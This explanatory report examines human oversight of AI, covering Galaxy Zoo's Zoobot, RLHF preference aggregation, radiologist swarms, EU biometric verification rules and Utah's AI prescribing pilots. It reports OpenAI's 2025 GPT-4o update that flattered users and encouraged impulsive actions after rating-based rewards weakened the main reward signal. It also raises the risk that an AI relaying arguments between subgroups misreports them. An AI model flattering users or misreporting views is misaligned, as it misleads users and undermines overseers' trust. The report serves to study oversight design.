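But the rule also hid some rare objects. The last question for volunteers covered features such as gravitational lenses, galaxies whose mass bends the light of a more distant galaxy behind them. Zoobot did not predict answers to that question, so an image could leave the queue because its galaxy looked smooth, even if it contained a lens.

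The team later put 22,587 of the incompletely classified images into a phone app where volunteers judged only whether each one contained a lens. Volunteers found 21 of the project's 57 lenses only through this app. Experts gave 27 of the 57 the lowest of three confidence grades. At six to ten votes per image, the search took roughly 135,000 to 226,000 quick votes, between a sixth and just over a quarter of the votes that Zoobot had saved.

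Euclid, a European space telescope, will photograph about 100 million galaxies in enough detail to classify. Volunteers in all Galaxy Zoo projects have classified fewer than 2 million in 15 years, so they could not keep up with Euclid even if the queue were much shorter. Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, therefore asked 9,976 volunteers about 114,000 galaxies and used the answers to adapt Zoobot to Euclid's images. Zoobot then classified about 380,000 galaxies in a separate set of images, so the volunteers' votes affected the resulting catalogue only through the model.

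This changes the best way to allocate votes. With 200,000 votes, a project could get 40 votes on each of 5,000 galaxies or five on each of 40,000. Five votes describe each galaxy less precisely, but the model learns from eight times as many galaxies. Walmsley and colleagues chose five votes for most galaxies, hypothesizing that a wider variety of galaxies would help the model more than more precise labels would.

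They also collected 25 votes on each of 3,500 galaxies to measure the model's performance. When more than 80% of volunteers agreed on an answer, the model gave that answer at least 95% of the time on every question. It did worse on galaxies the volunteers disagreed about.

Some smaller projects still use the votes directly. Galaxy Zoo's *Exciting Results from Cosmic Disco* describes one in which 20 volunteers judged how far each of about 7,000 galaxies had progressed through a collision, and the team combined their votes into a score. In another, Clump Scout II, volunteers correct boxes that a model has drawn around star-forming regions. This resembles confirming, but its purpose is to retrain the model, which will eventually search more than 250 million images.

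### Training a language model on people's choices

Companies that build chatbots also train models on the judgments of many people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarizes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
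3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

Here *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the scores of answers A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

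Raters finish their work before the language model writes most of its answers, and none of them can stop a particular answer from reaching a user. The reward model scores answers in their place. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model may learn to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and that the reward model's scores for such answers may be unreliable.

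Training can also turn a small majority into near-unanimity. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with nuanced caveats. The Bradley-Terry formula represents this split as a score difference of about 0.41 in favour of direct answers.

Developers usually penalize the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, and the strength of this penalty, often written *β*, affects how much that difference matters. If the model originally gave both kinds of answer equally often, an ideally trained model gives direct answers with odds of 1.5^(1/*β*) to 1. With *β* = 1, it gives them 60% of the time, the same as the raters' split. With a weaker penalty of *β* = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so less than 2% of its answers are the kind that 40%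 of raters prefer.

Zoobot keeps more of this information because it predicts how the votes will divide. A Bradley-Terry score for each answer cannot distinguish a group in which 60% of people always choose the direct answer and 40% never do from a group in which everyone chooses it 60% of the time. In the second group, a model that always answers directly would not disappoint anyone very much.

### Measuring disagreement and preserving it

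In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers to each. Three of the answers differed in the values they expressed, such as traditional or secular ones. People's preferences varied widely within every country.

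The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English answers almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. The 41% figure may exaggerate the gap, because the main analysis leaves out cases where people chose the fourth answer, an ordinary one from the language model Llama.

Raters cannot express some of their preferences if the models' answers are so similar. A grieving person might prefer a religious reply, but a rater cannot choose one if every answer is secular. When the researchers generated four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this figure to 60%.

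Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. It records which choices came from the same person, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests. Developers can therefore check whether a disagreement comes from two groups with consistent preferences.

In a separate test, the researchers trained models to favour particular values. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers did little better than the originals, while those trained on deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the test shows that models can learn minority preferences from varied answers, but not that real users would be more satisfied.

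Keeping every vote also keeps the mistakes. Raters get tired, interpret instructions differently and may favour an answer because it is longer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* adds that some choices reflect no real preference. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines hate-speech labels from three people per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean one person misread the post. Asking the same people to judge again makes it easier to tell a stable preference from a mistake.

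A developer who has preserved the disagreement among raters still has to decide how to use it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes two approaches. One learns separate rewards for different groups or individuals, and the other predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) takes the second approach, and its predicted distributions have several peaks more often when raters disagree more. But if everyone gets the same answer, someone still has to choose whose preference it follows.

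### When advice is enough

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

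Users in a small trial liked OpenAI's updated model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The testers could only advise, and OpenAI released the update anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and later committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when user tests look good. That commitment brings the expert testers' role closer to confirming a release, while ordinary users' ratings remain advice.

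Human advice is well suited to work with many similar cases, because each judgment can improve the answers to all of them. Nobody could confirm 100 million galaxy classifications one at a time, but a few votes on a small share of them can train a model that classifies the rest. But earlier advice may not help with a case that is unlike the others, and someone has to look at it directly.

Advice also works better when new judgments keep improving the model and someone checks for that improvement, which has to be done on cases the model did not learn from. Pearson and colleagues report that Zoobot matched volunteers' confident answers to the first question 100% of the time, but caution that they tested it on images from its training data.

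Finally, it should be possible to correct mistakes later. Astronomers can go back to an image of a galaxy that Zoobot misclassified, as the search for lenses showed. OpenAI could restore its earlier model within days, but it could not undo what people had done on the flattering model's advice. A bank could train its loan model on officers' ratings and still require an officer to confirm each refusal, since an applicant who needs the money this week cannot wait for the next version of the model.

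## Radiologists deciding as a swarm

Unlike Galaxy Zoo's volunteers, the members of a swarm can see the group's answer as it forms and change their own answers along the way. The idea comes from honeybees, whose scouts signal for rival nest sites until the colony settles on one. Unanimous AI sells a platform called Swarm that lets people do something similar over the internet.

Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, tried the platform on 50 chest X-rays. Thirteen radiologists from Stanford and Duke universities, in one group of seven and one of six, judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia:

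1. Each radiologist looks at the X-ray alone and enters a probability, which the others do not see.
2. A puck appears in the middle of everyone's screen, surrounded by five answers that range from "0–5%" to "85–100%".
3. Each radiologist uses a mouse to place a magnet that pulls the puck towards an answer.
4. Software combines the pulls and moves the puck, giving more influence to people whose behaviour suggests more conviction.
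5. Everyone sees the puck move and can hold firm, ease off or switch to another answer.
6. The puck settles on one answer, usually after 15 to 60 seconds, and the software calculates a more exact probability from the pulls.

The last calculation favours the stronger side because the software squares the total pull on each answer and uses the squares as weights to average the answers' midpoints. Suppose a group pulls with a force of 3 towards "5–25%", which has a midpoint of 15%, and with a force of 2 towards "0–5%", which has a midpoint of 2.5%. The weights are 9/13 and 4/13, and the result is 11.2%. Without squaring, it would be 10%.

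### What a moving puck can and cannot pass on

If one of seven radiologists notices a faint shadow that the others have missed, she will lose a vote six to one. In a swarm, she can pull hard on the puck and refuse to move, and colleagues who were unsure may look again. But they cannot ask her what she saw, because the participants are anonymous and cannot talk. Her pull has the same effect on the puck even if she has mistaken a rib for a shadow.

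Interaction can therefore spread an error as easily as an insight. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) measured this in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, with 60 trials of 20 people each. Participants answered a question with two options, such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science and technology improve their lives. They then saw how the others had answered and could change their own answers.

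The share of correct answers rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in the 33 groups that began with a correct majority and fell by an average of 6.3 points in the 26 that began with a wrong majority. In one group, the share of members who were wrong rose from 53% to 74%. People who were wrong changed their answers more often than people who were right (21% against 13%), but not often enough to prevent the average decline in those 26 groups.

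Giving some people more influence can help a minority win. In the mathematical model that Becker and colleagues use, the original majority tends to grow as long as

Π / (1 − Π) > *R*

where Π is the majority's share of the group, and *R* is the average influence of a minority member divided by that of a majority member. If seven radiologists split five to two, the left side is 2.5, so the two need more than 2.5 times as much influence each to turn the group. Software that rewards conviction makes this possible, which is an improvement only if the people with more conviction are right more often.

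Interaction can also make a group look surer than its evidence warrants. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and five radiologists privately put the probability at 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%. With a cut-off of 50%, they vote three to two against pneumonia. If they see one another's estimates and each moves three quarters of the way to the average of 44%, the estimates become 38%, 40.5%, 43%, 48% and 50.5%. The average hasn't changed, but the vote is now four to one against pneumonia, so someone who sees only the vote would think the case had become clearer.

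In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. When students saw others' estimates, their own became more similar and they grew more confident, but their groups did not become significantly more accurate.

Other experiments have found that exchanging numerical estimates improves them, especially if people form their own opinions first and then have equal influence. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people and found that the effect of these exchanges depends on the structure of the network and the estimates people start with. The radiologists formed their own opinions first, but the software was designed to give them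 unequal influence.

### Fifty chest X-rays

Twenty of the 50 patients had pneumonia. The radiologists were right 76% of the time on average when judging alone. The table compares the groups with CheXMax, a neural network that Patel and colleagues had trained on a large set of labelled X-rays.

| | Correct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the separate answers | 80% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
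| Average of the separate probabilities | 80% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Swarm | 84% | 70.0% | 93.3% |
| CheXMax | 82% | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| CheXMax, with the swarm on uncertain images | 91% | 87.5% | 93.3% |

CheXMax rarely missed pneumonia but raised many false alarms, while the swarms did the reverse. To combine them, Patel and colleagues replaced the model's 20 least certain answers with the swarms' answers for the same images. The combined accuracy is 92% in the paper's text but 91% in its table. The table is probably right, because the sensitivity and specificity, each based on 50 images, also work out to 91 correct verdicts out of 100.

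The other counts in the paper show where the gain came from.

| | The 30 images the model kept | The 20 uncertain images |
|---|---|---|
| CheXMax correct | 28 of 30 (93%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Swarm verdicts correct | 49 of 60 (82%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |

The model's confidence was a good indicator of which of its answers were likely to be wrong, and the swarms were much more accurate than the model on the images it was uncertain about. They were less accurate on the rest, so letting them decide every image would have lowered the accuracy to 84%. On the uncertain images, the swarms disagreed with the model in 11 verdicts. In all 11, the model had weakly favoured pneumonia and the swarm said there was none. The swarm was right in ten of them.

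The grid lists this case as a swarm that advises, because the radiologists cannot stop the diagnoses that the model makes alone. But the swarm's answer is final on the 20 uncertain images. This arrangement is a sorting step, like the one in the MASAI trial, and the grid does not cover sorting steps. The swarm does not confirm the model's answers, because the radiologists never saw them. No human checked the two images on which the model was wrong but not uncertain.

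### How much of the gain comes from swarming?

The swarms beat the majority vote by four verdicts out of 100, two in each group. Both groups judged X-rays from the same 50 patients, so their 100 verdicts are weaker evidence than verdicts on 100 different patients would be.

Averaging the radiologists' separate probabilities did almost as well as the swarms. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher probability than one without it. It was 0.868 for the swarms, 0.853 for the averages and 0.938 for CheXMax. Patel and colleagues did not report how the combined system would have done with averages in place of swarms. If averages had corrected most of the same false alarms, a hospital could get most of the benefit without bringing seven radiologists together at once.

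The radiologists also looked at each X-ray a second time when they swarmed, so some might have corrected themselves without seeing the puck. The X-ray study had no control for this, whereas Lorenz and colleagues included one in which people answered the same question several times without learning what others thought.

Another weak point is how Patel and colleagues chose which images counted as uncertain. CheXMax diagnoses pneumonia when its score exceeds about 4%, and they treated scores from 2.5% to 5.5% as uncertain. They describe this band as lying around the model's average prediction, which would depend on the test images, whereas a hospital has to set its band before the next patients arrive. This objection may apply only to the band's width, because they also give 4% as the model's cut-off, which they set on other images. They tried other widths, and the combination beat the model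 alone when it passed anywhere from 6% to 32% of the images to the radiologists, but they tested every width on the same 50 X-rays.

Unanimous AI, whose staff helped write the paper, has an interest in the result. The company promotes such studies on its *Publications* page, which is on the same site as its products. This makes replication by others more valuable, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

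In *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists*, Shah, Astuto Arouche Nunes and colleagues (2022), all at the University of California, San Francisco, tested a swarm platform on 36 knee scans. Three experienced radiologists and five trainees looked for damage to the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee. They judged the scans individually and then, at least 15 days later, as swarms. The researchers compared the answers with what surgeons had found inside the knee.

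| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with surgeons (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced radiologists, majority vote | 100% | 13% | 0.11 |
| Experienced radiologists, swarm | 90% | 53% | 0.34 |
| Trainees, majority vote | 100% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Trainees, swarm | 95% | 33% | 0.37 |

The experienced radiologists' swarm correctly cleared eight of the 15 undamaged knees, compared with two for their majority vote, but missed two of the 21 damaged ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether an unnecessary operation or a missed tear does more harm. Shah and colleagues say their study was too small to establish a statistically significant difference. It also had no second round of separate answers to control for the advantage of a second look. The long gap made participants less likely to remember their first answers but did not remove that advantage.

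An AI trained on labels from the university's radiologists and trainees had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 13%, the same as the experienced radiologists' majority vote. It may have learned their tendency to see damage in healthy knees. If so, its agreement with them would be poor evidence that a knee is damaged. Shah and colleagues suggest training such models on swarm answers instead, but have not tested this.

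### Swarms that talk

A puck shows which way people lean but not why. Unanimous AI's newer platform, Thinkscape, lets people explain their reasons in text. It divides a large group into subgroups of about five, since a conversation among 30 people soon becomes a series of monologues. An AI agent in each subgroup picks out the main points and sends them to the agents in other subgroups, which add them to the conversations there. The software gives priority to points that challenge the receiving subgroup. If a subgroup is sure that the Los Angeles Dodgers will win a baseball game, its agent is likely to report another subgroup's reasons why they might lose.

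In the forecasting studies, a language model estimates from each person's messages which answer that person supports and how strongly. The software averages these estimates, and the participants don't take a final vote.

Two studies tested this on sports forecasts. In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in an Authentic Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), sports fans predicted the winners of baseball games. In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026), sports fans predicted basketball games against the spread, a handicap that bookmakers set to make both sides about equally likely to win the bet. In a third study, *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues), people thought of new uses for traffic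 cones and toilet plungers.

| Task | People | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 20–25 per session, 59 games | 58% correct | Betting odds implied about 55% |
| Basketball | 25–30 per session, 50 games | 62% correct | Individuals 52%, the prediction market Polymarket 54.8%, chance 50% |
| Brainstorming | Two groups of about 75 | 75% of 147 surveys preferred the platform | One large chat room |

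The baseball paper emphasizes the 27 games where groups had high confidence. They were right in 78% of those games, but in only 41% of the other 32. A group that could tell which of its own answers to trust would be very useful for oversight, just as CheXMax's uncertainty was, but 59 games are too few to be sure that these groups could do that.

Groups that were only guessing would have about a 6% chance of getting the basketball result. The paper also reports 68%, but only after leaving out the 12 games that people discussed least. Each participant made a private prediction before the discussion, so the researchers could have compared the swarm with a majority vote of the same people. They compared it only with individuals and outside markets, so the study cannot separate the benefit of conversation from that of combining many opinions.

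An earlier study, *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), did make this comparison. Groups of 25 to 30 people chose players for a fantasy football team each week for 11 weeks. The swarm's picks averaged 86.8 points, compared with 74.2 for the most popular choices in a survey of the same people. But the popular choices also did worse than the typical individual, who scored 77.2. They were a weak baseline because combining the favourite player for each position does not produce a sensible way to spend a limited budget.

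The brainstorming study measured participants' preferences, not the quality of their ideas. It also compared small linked subgroups with one room of 75 people, so participants might have been just as happy in small groups without any AI.

*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026), the best-controlled of these experiments, tested a different kind of agent, one that looked up relevant facts during a discussion. Groups of four or five fans made predictions about 34 baseball games. The agent joined a random half of the groups, then switched to the other half after every question. Groups picked the winner 76.4% of the time with the agent and 60.0% of the time without it. The agent did not improve their predictions of the total number of runs, which were right 41.2% of the time with it and 44.9% without it.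 The study shows that more facts can help a discussion, but it did not test whether a swarm beats separate discussions, because the agent did not link groups together.

Unanimous AI employs three of the four authors on each sports paper and three of the six on the brainstorming paper. The others work at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Using a swarm to check an AI

In the conversational studies, people forecast games, chose players or thought of ideas, and nobody had to find a mistake in an AI's work. Fans add information when they pool what they know about a pitcher, whereas an overseer has to notice that a confident, well-written answer is wrong. A group may do this worse if its members see one another start to accept the answer.

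The radiology studies are closer to oversight because people and a model judged the same cases, and the swarm's answer could replace the model's. They tentatively support asking a swarm for a second opinion when a model's confidence is low. They do not test a swarm that sees the model's proposal and accepts or rejects it. Such a test would need to include some wrong proposals and compare the swarm's decisions with separate votes by the same people, who should also get a second look at each case.

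Conversational swarms raise a further problem for oversight, because an AI chooses which arguments spread and estimates what the participants think. If the same language model serves every subgroup, it could misreport an argument in the same way to all of them. A direct vote at the end would at least show whether the software had estimated the participants' views correctly.

Swarms also use a lot of expert time, even though their sessions are short. Seven radiologists who spend a minute on one X-ray use seven minutes of expert time, and they all have to be free at the same time, whereas people who vote separately can do so whenever they have time. This rules out swarms for the hundreds of requests that an AI agent may make in a day, but not for a few difficult cases that a hospital can save for a weekly session.

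The hospital also has to be able to explain the decision in those cases. A patient cannot learn from the path of a puck why anonymous radiologists ruled out pneumonia, but a text discussion leaves a record of their reasons. In either kind of swarm, the radiologists should first answer separately, as they did in Patel and colleagues' study. Once the true diagnosis is known, the hospital can compare these answers with the final one and count the mistakes that the interaction corrected and those it introduced.

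## Rules that fix who must confirm: EU biometric checks and Utah's AI prescribing

In some fields, lawmakers or regulators, rather than the organization using the AI, decide who has to confirm its output. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires two people to check certain face matches and other biometric identifications. In Utah, a company's AI prescribes acne treatments under an agreement with the state. A physician approves every prescription at first, and the review becomes less strict as the number of patients grows.

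### Two people for each match

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems. Its fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. For example, a stadium that compares faces in the crowd with a list of banned fans may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

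The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so this exception could remove much of the rule's effect. The rest of Article 14 would still require that their overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop the system, but one person can meet those requirements.

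The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the rule's start date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, and the Parliament and the Council both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date.

The grid lists this rule under individual experts because each person verifies the match alone. If neither sees the other's answer, they also form a crowd of two that must agree. But the Act requires only "separate" verification and does not bar the second person from knowing the first one's decision. Its preamble also allows the person who operates the system to be one of the two.

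### How much the second person adds

Suppose each verifier accepts 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both accept 10% of 10%, or 1%, of false matches. If the second person simply repeats the first one's answer, both accept 10%, the same as with one verifier.

Most pairs will be somewhere in between. If each person accepts a share *p* of false matches, and *κ* is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two judges, the share that both accept is *p*² + *κp*(1 − *p*). With a *p* of 10% and a kappa of 0.5, that is 5.5%.

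The table applies this to 110 alerts, 100 false and 10 true, on the assumption that each verifier also wrongly rejects 10% of the true matches.

| Who checks | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Two people with independent errors | 1 | 8.1 | 11% |
| Two people with a kappa of 0.5 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 39% |
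| Two people, the second repeating the first | 10 | 9 | 53% |

The two people's errors are hard to make independent because the system searches a database for the most similar face. Many of its false matches will be lookalikes, and a lookalike who fools one person will probably fool the other. Hiding the first person's answer prevents copying but doesn't stop both people from making the same mistake. Giving the second person different evidence, such as footage from another camera, would help more.

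The second check also rejects some true matches. That is reasonable if a match leads to an arrest, but less so in a search for a missing child.

### Utah's three stages

Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients, choosing from a short list of products that people apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

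1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

An individual expert confirms the AI's prescriptions only in the first stage. In the second, the physician can only correct mistakes after they happen, and in the third, most prescriptions never reach a physician. The short list of products still limits what the AI can do at every stage.

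The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets out the state's terms. The office signed it with the state's licensing division and Nolla's parent company. The agreement runs for 12 months from the launch. Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its own proposal, and any change to the protocol needs the written consent of all parties. The agreement also provides for state-vetted auditors to validate the results. It grants relief from certain rules but states that this is not an endorsement, and Nolla may not suggest otherwise in its advertising.

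Utah had already tried staged review with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then check a random 10%. Tanner (2026) reported in November in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner was still authorizing every request.

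### What a clean record proves

If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the AI's true error rate could still be close to 3%. At an error rate of exactly 3%, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* cases without an error is about 3/*n*, which is about 0.6% for 500 cases.

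These limits assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only half, the error rate could be nearly 6% even after 100 cases in which the physician found no errors. Physicians who approve one good prescription after another may well become less attentive, as users of AI agents do.

A combined record can also make a problem with one treatment harder to see. If the first 100 patients were spread evenly over five treatments, each treatment would have only 20 cases, and 20 cases without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. Doctronic avoids this by counting each class of drug separately, and 250 renewals without an error lower the limit for a class to about 1.2%. Either company would need a new record after a major change to its AI, because the old one would describe a system that patients no longer use.

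In the last stage, the chance that a weekly sample contains at least one error depends on the sample's size. The table shows this chance, assuming the sample is random and the AI issues many more prescriptions than anyone checks.

| Prescriptions checked per week | True error rate 0.1% | True error rate 1% | True error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

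If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, a weekly sample of 20 has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of containing no errors, so it reveals an error in only 18% of weeks. On average, the first error turns up after five and a half weeks. By then, about 55 patients will have received a wrong prescription if the AI writes 1,000 a week. Over 12 weeks, the chance of finding at least one error rises to 91%. Small samples can therefore reveal a persistent problem, but only slowly, and they are nearly useless for detecting an error that affects one patient in a thousand.

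A 10% sample, as in Doctronic's plan, grows with the number of prescriptions. If there were 1,000 prescriptions a week and 1% were wrong, the sample would include at least one error in 63% of weeks. But nine out of ten mistakes would still go unreviewed. This may be acceptable for an acne cream that irritates someone's skin, because the patient can stop using it and complain. Neither sample gives much protection to a patient who is wrongly prescribed a drug that can damage an organ without noticeable symptoms.

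### When review counts as review

Utah may soon define these differences in law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft that the state's AI office published on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches the patient, and can change or reject it. Five things do not count:

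- checking a sample of outputs;
- looking at an output only once the patient already has it;
- making sure that the software worked or that nobody left part of a form blank, without judging the output itself;
- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
- review by someone with too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge them.

By this definition, only Nolla's first stage includes meaningful review, and even that stage would not qualify if the physician had to approve prescriptions too quickly. The draft would allow systems that act before review, or without it, only under a temporary agreement with the state. Nolla already has such an agreement, so the draft would not ban its later stages.

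The fourth item excludes what Baum and Laux call a corrective human. The fifth excludes people who have the power to refuse but no realistic chance of using it well. Article 14(5) also requires the people who confirm a match to have competence and authority, but it sets no minimum time for looking at the match.

### Can a required human protect a bad system?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that they have two flaws. The first is that people often can't do what the policies ask. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) summarizes evidence that people accept wrong outputs from machines, override correct ones, and benefit inconsistently from training or from seeing the system's confidence level. Ironically, developers often build such systems to avoid human mistakes and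 then rely on the same humans to catch the systems' mistakes.

The second flaw follows from the first. A government may buy a face-recognition system that is too inaccurate to use alone because two people are supposed to check each match. If those checks don't work, the requirement has made the public less safe, since the government might otherwise have rejected the system.

The first claim has stronger evidence than the second. Experiments can measure how often people miss errors, but it is harder to find out whether an agency would have rejected a system without a promise of human oversight. Sterz and colleagues point out that people do catch some errors. A weak check can also be better than none if the system would be used anyway. Green's objection is strongest when officials are still deciding whether to use a system and treat the human check as a reason to approve it.

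The Doctronic pilot shows how officials and doctors can disagree at that point. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. Tanner reports that the board believed a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, so it wanted the state to suspend the pilot pending further discussion. The state answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" when the AI's decisions were compared with those of the supervising clinicians. This is useful evidence about the AI's decisions, but it answers the board's objection only if the clinicians reassessed the patients themselves. Otherwise, they could have missed the same things as the AI.

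### Who takes the blame

If a required check fails, it is easy to blame the person who made it. Chiodo and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a faulty system and so allows it to stay in use. After the fatal Uber crash in 2018, the operator bore criminal and civil liability. Yet the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without giving the operator anything to do, and investigators criticized the company's safety culture. In another of their examples, two firearms got past an automated scanner at a sports stadium, and the public explanation was "human error".

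The AI Act requires "effective" oversight, and GDPR guidance calls for "meaningful" oversight. Chiodo and colleagues argue that someone who can only let a system proceed or halt it provides neither, but they find that the law does not specify what developers should build instead. Under their classification, the two people who confirm a face match may be only trivial monitors. They prefer to involve the human at several points, although this makes it harder to trace a mistake to one person's decision. They therefore want courts not to hold the human liable for the whole failure unless that person acted with malice or serious negligence.

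British rulings on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, offer a possible model for cases where nobody can tell which decision caused the harm. Some workers had breathed in asbestos at several workplaces and could not prove which exposure had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. In a case involving AI, a court might similarly divide the cost between the developer, the hospital and the clinician. But an injured patient would then lose part of the compensation if one of them went bankrupt. For a similar reason, Parliament changed the mesothelioma rule later that year to let victims claim the full amount from any responsible employer.

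Utah's draft takes a similar approach to systems that act before a clinician reviews their output. Nonalgorithmic reports that anyone who controls such a system would be liable as a health care provider, and that a patient could recover the full amount from any one of the parties in control. A clinician who acts on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. Nolla's current agreement forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

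The threat of blame can also change people's judgments. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when no AI was involved and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. It fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The cases were fictional, but they suggest that a clinician takes a legal risk by overruling an AI. A clinician who fears a lawsuit may then agree with the AI too readily, which would defeat the purpose of asking for a second judgment.

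In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% for one who also read it beforehand. Reading the scan independently first may therefore protect the radiologist as well as the patient.

### What overseers need

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The person must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control their own actions and want to reduce the risk. They argue that the first three also make someone morally responsible. If they are right, the Uber operator's lack of time made the operator a poor safeguard and also made it unfair to blame them.

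Training can improve what overseers know, but training about automation bias won't help a verifier who has five seconds to check each face. Overseers with the authority to refuse also need enough time to use it and protection from an employer who wants fewer refusals. A police force could, for example, record refusals without counting them against the officers who make them.

An organisation can also test its overseers before relying on them. For the two-person rule, it could mix known false matches into the ordinary alerts and record how often both people accept one. This measures the pair's joint error rate, which testing each person separately could not do without assuming that their errors are independent. If the pair accepts none of 300 planted matches, their joint error rate on matches of that kind is probably below 1%. The planted matches would need to include lookalikes, and the test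 would need repeating because people may become less careful afterwards.

Under Green's institutional remedy, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works before adopting it. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would address the second flaw he identifies, because officials could no longer use an untested human check to justify a system.

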